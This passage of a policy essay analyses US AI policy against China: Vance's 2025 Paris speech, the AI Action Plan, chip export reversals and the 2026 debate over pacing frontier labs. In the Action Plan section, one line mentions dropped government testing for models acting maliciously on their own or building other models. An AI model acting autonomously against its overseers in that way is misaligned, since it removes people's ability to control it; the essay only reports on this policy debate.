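Reports on K3's successor also conflict. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December, the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models may account for some of the difference.

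Chinese developers are several months behind on most of these measurements and years behind on none. The premise that China is close is now sound, though a lead of about six months is still long enough to allow rules that delay developers by only weeks.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the committee is right, slower American progress would slow China too. The natural remedy is to protect American models better, which might require more rules for American companies.

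### Vance in Paris

Vance took the administration's case abroad on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit that France and India hosted in Paris. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, began by telling the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety, the subject of the first summit in the series, but about "AI opportunity". He then announced four points:

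- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the preferred partner of countries adopting it.
- "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would follow a "pro-worker growth path", with AI making workers more productive instead of replacing them.

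He aimed the second point mainly at Europe. He complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, its data protection law. He said the GDPR's costs had led some small firms to block European users. Neither is an AI safety law, and he did not mention the EU's AI Act, which is the closer parallel to Biden's order. He mentioned American policy only briefly, promising that the coming action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

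Vance gave several reasons for regulating AI less, including economic growth and free speech. He compared AI to the steam engine and said a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He also objected to governments deciding which opinions count as misinformation, and recalled an American image generator that had depicted George Washington as black.

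Vance also accused large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. When a "massive incumbent" requests such rules, he said, governments should ask who benefits. This is a serious argument, and he could have had in mind proposals like Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. But it applies poorly to Biden's order, which put its reporting duties on developers of the largest models and not on start-ups. It is also hard to reconcile with the race argument, because the incumbents Vance distrusted were the same companies that kept the United States ahead of China.

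Vance came closest to the race argument in a passage about electricity. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He did not say whom the United States had to beat. The obstacle he described was a shortage of power, and he accused allies of making it worse by driving reliable energy off their grids.

Vance turned to foreign adversaries about ten minutes into the fifteen-minute speech, after his complaint about ideological bias, and spent less than two minutes on them. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking dangerous capabilities. He also warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", saying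 that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

Vance never named China, but his reference to Chinese telecoms equipment was obvious. He proposed countering China through security measures, cooperation with allies and a refusal to buy its products. Sullivan had made much the same case for American digital infrastructure in October 2024, while also defending safeguards. Vance did not argue that European rules would weaken American companies and leave the market to Chinese ones, which would have connected the two parts of his speech.

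Near the end of his Paris speech, Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters", though he did not say which concerns should stay.

### The declaration the United States did not sign

About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In the nonbinding text, signatories called for AI to be open, safe and trustworthy, among other things, but did not commit to slowing or testing any model.

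The race argument gives little reason to reject a voluntary statement that China had also accepted. Signing it could hardly have put American developers at a disadvantage, unless Washington expected to take its promises more seriously than Beijing would. Vance did not explain the refusal in his speech, but his hostility to international rules that "strangle" AI and his administration's dislike of the language of inclusion are simpler explanations. Britain's government also refused to sign but gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

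Vance's complaint about regulation found some sympathy in Europe. President Emmanuel Macron, his host, had told the summit the day before that Europe needed to simplify its rules and catch up with the rest of the world. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Like Vance, he wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, but he thought governments at the summit had paid too little attention to the security risks of such a fast-moving technology.

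## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and chip sales to China

On 23 July 2025, the White House released "Winning the Race", the plan Trump had ordered in January. His advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security) signed it. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) made the race the starting point for all federal AI policy. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read this as a race with China, although the advisers' introduction names no rival.

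### From the race to three pillars

The introduction begins with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The advisers reasoned that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. From this they drew three tasks, which they called pillars:

1. American companies must develop and distribute AI faster than their competitors, so the government should remove regulations that hinder them.
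2. AI needs data centres, chip factories and electricity, so the government should make these quicker to build.
3. Allies should build on American chips, models and applications, so the government should promote exports while keeping the technology from adversaries.

In this account, the winner is the country whose technology is most widely used, which is closer to Jeffrey Ding's idea of diffusion than to a contest to build the best model. The advisers also compared the AI race to the moon race, but the comparison fits badly because a landing settled the moon race, whereas countries can keep gaining and losing users indefinitely.

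The AI Action Plan said that slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than any lack of good models. It listed distrust of the technology, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. The last of these is close to Jake Sullivan's claim that safeguards speed adoption. But the plan put deregulation first, and repeated Vance's warning in Paris that onerous rules would paralyse the technology. It objected that Biden's 2023 executive order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a prediction about later rules.

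The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes both the plan and the 2023 order as applying mainly to government. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to start carrying out the plan by speeding up permits for data centres, promoting exports of complete American AI packages, and stopping agencies from buying models with what he considered ideological bias.

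### Where the advisers named China

They named China in only three places:

- CAISI should test Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".
- American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid".
- The United States should counter Chinese influence in international bodies, where Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

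Elsewhere they wrote of "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors". None of the three passages concerns safety rules for American developers.

The comparison of power grids is the most substantial. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly a third of total US capacity. American capacity has about doubled since 1980, so it did not really stagnate after the 1970s, though the amount of electricity generated barely grew for some fifteen years after 2005. If power is the main constraint on AI, China's advantage is a good reason to build power plants faster, but not to drop a reporting duty.

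### The plan and Biden's memorandum

The plan and Biden's October 2024 memorandum overlap a good deal.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The AI Safety Institute seeks voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release; other agencies run classified tests | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers, and also examines adversaries' models |
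| Interpretability research | General priority for research on AI safety and trustworthiness | A dedicated programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Biosecurity | Classified tests of models; work on better screening of DNA orders | Federally funded institutions must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Permitting | White House chief of staff coordinates faster permits | Exemptions from environmental review, lighter air and water rules, federal land for data centres |
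| Energy and climate | Clean power for data centres | Nuclear and geothermal power, and a longer life for existing plants; rejection of "radical climate dogma" |
| Skilled immigration | A national security priority | No measure; training for American workers |
| International bodies | A strategy to promote norms on safe AI, including guidance on engaging competitors | Opposition to "burdensome regulations" and to Chinese influence |

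The AI Action Plan kept much of the safety work, nearly always on grounds of national security. It called for testing frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because America led in AI, the plan argued, the dangers in its models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon possess, which made the lead over China a reason for testing. The plan justified interpretability research, which tries to find out why a model produces a particular output, on the grounds that the armed forces would struggle to use unpredictable systems.

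The AI Action Plan went further than Biden on biosecurity. It called for enforcement of the DNA screening requirement instead of "voluntary attestation", so the administration was willing to impose a binding rule where it took a danger seriously. However, the rule applies to research institutions that buy DNA, and AI developers still had no duty to test their models or report on them.

The AI Action Plan dropped two of the dangers Biden had wanted tested: models acting maliciously on their own and models building other models. It also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guidance on AI risks. That deletion reflects the administration's views on free speech and climate, not competition with China.

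The plan's omission of immigration is harder to reconcile with a race. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees. A government concerned only with staying ahead would want to keep attracting researchers from China. Two months after the plan, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

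Many technology executives welcomed the plan. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and liked its focus on AI's benefits. More than 90 labour, consumer and other advocacy groups called for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead, arguing that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules. They questioned whose interests the plan served more than whether China was close in the AI race.

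Three days after Trump's plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The Chinese plan's 13 points include a central role for the United Nations, help for developing countries and shared systems for testing risks. Like the American plan, it was a bid for foreign users and influence. It did not commit China to slow its developers, so supporters of the race argument had no reason to worry less about Chinese competition.

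### State AI laws

With no federal law on AI safety, the main regulatory threat to developers came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep a version of the moratorium, said that China "hated" it, as did the governor of California and a teachers' union leader. Opponents of the moratorium rarely mentioned China. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and the imitation of musicians' voices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did discuss China in a New York Times article that June. He sympathised with the worry about competition but thought the moratorium "far too blunt", and preferred tighter controls on chips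 as a way to deal with China.

Three weeks after the vote, Trump's advisers put a weaker version in the Action Plan. They told agencies to limit AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, while respecting "prudent laws". They justified this by the risk of wasting money, not by competition with China.

Trump used the race argument that autumn. In November he wrote that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us". On 11 December he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. In it he described a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

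Fifty different sets of rules could be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, but a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. The case for leniency therefore has to rest on the race argument, and Trump gave no estimate of how much state laws had delayed any developer. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei still opposed Trump on state laws a year later, arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

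### The reversals on chips

Officials and companies who agreed that America must stay ahead of China recommended opposite policies on chip sales, and the administration switched between them several times.

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In May the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, saying its limits on chip exports would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle tier. On the same day the department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American export rules. Both May measures were meant to keep other countries buying from America.

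Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also connected the decision to a trade deal in which China agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump secured 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales for the government. Neither the magnets nor the money has anything to do with leading in AI. A week after Nvidia's announcement, the Action Plan described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. It recommended tracking the location of chips and imposing new controls on parts for chip-making machines.

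On 8 December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 performs six to seven times as many operations a second as the H20. The same day he promised an order to give AI companies "One Rulebook", arguing that state laws endangered the American lead.

The Commerce Department put the decision into effect in January 2026. It began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells in the United States.

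### Dependence or computing power

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that Chinese developers who could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, which would use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them around the world. If they could buy from Nvidia, they would keep writing software for its chips, making it harder to switch to another supplier. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia had a large financial interest in selling to China, a market he expected to be worth about $50 billion within a few years.

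Opponents of the sales argue that China's greatest shortage is computing power. Six days before Trump's decision on the H200, Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He criticised Biden for acting too slowly. Anthropic also gains if its Chinese competitors are short of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that money had never been his company's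 problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could meet Chinese demand, each Nvidia sale would take revenue from Huawei. But while Huawei sells everything it can make, as it probably did in 2025, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power. Huang's case would therefore be stronger if Chinese factories caught up.

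The Chinese government also undermined the dependence argument by showing that it could refuse to depend on American chips. In the summer and autumn of 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told them to stop ordering a different Nvidia chip. By October, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. In late February 2026 Nvidia still had no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. Huang could reply that Beijing was avoiding dependence because of the earlier American bans.

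Anthropic has called the controls "incredibly successful", but China's lag of only several months suggests otherwise, unless the lag would have been shorter without them. Chinese developers could also still rent American chips in data centres abroad. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. Under a Commerce Department rule, companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

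Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. If the estimate is right, controlling rented chips could extend the American lead by more than most safety rules would shorten it.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

By late 2026 the chief executives of leading American laboratories were asking to slow down. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on the use of AI to build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested making a new model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps develop the next one, and letting the government block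 training. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted safety talks with China while the export controls stayed in place. In September he had argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises that passage for never defining the lead. If the lead is about six months, two or three full waits would use it up unless China slowed too or chip controls widened the gap. Sacks, one of the three signatories of the Action Plan, dismissed the proposals as "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb the costs and small developers could not. This is an argument about competition among American companies. He had not objected to slowing down itself. In September, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow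 down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the laboratories to go ahead and do so, but without asking for a system of government approval in return.
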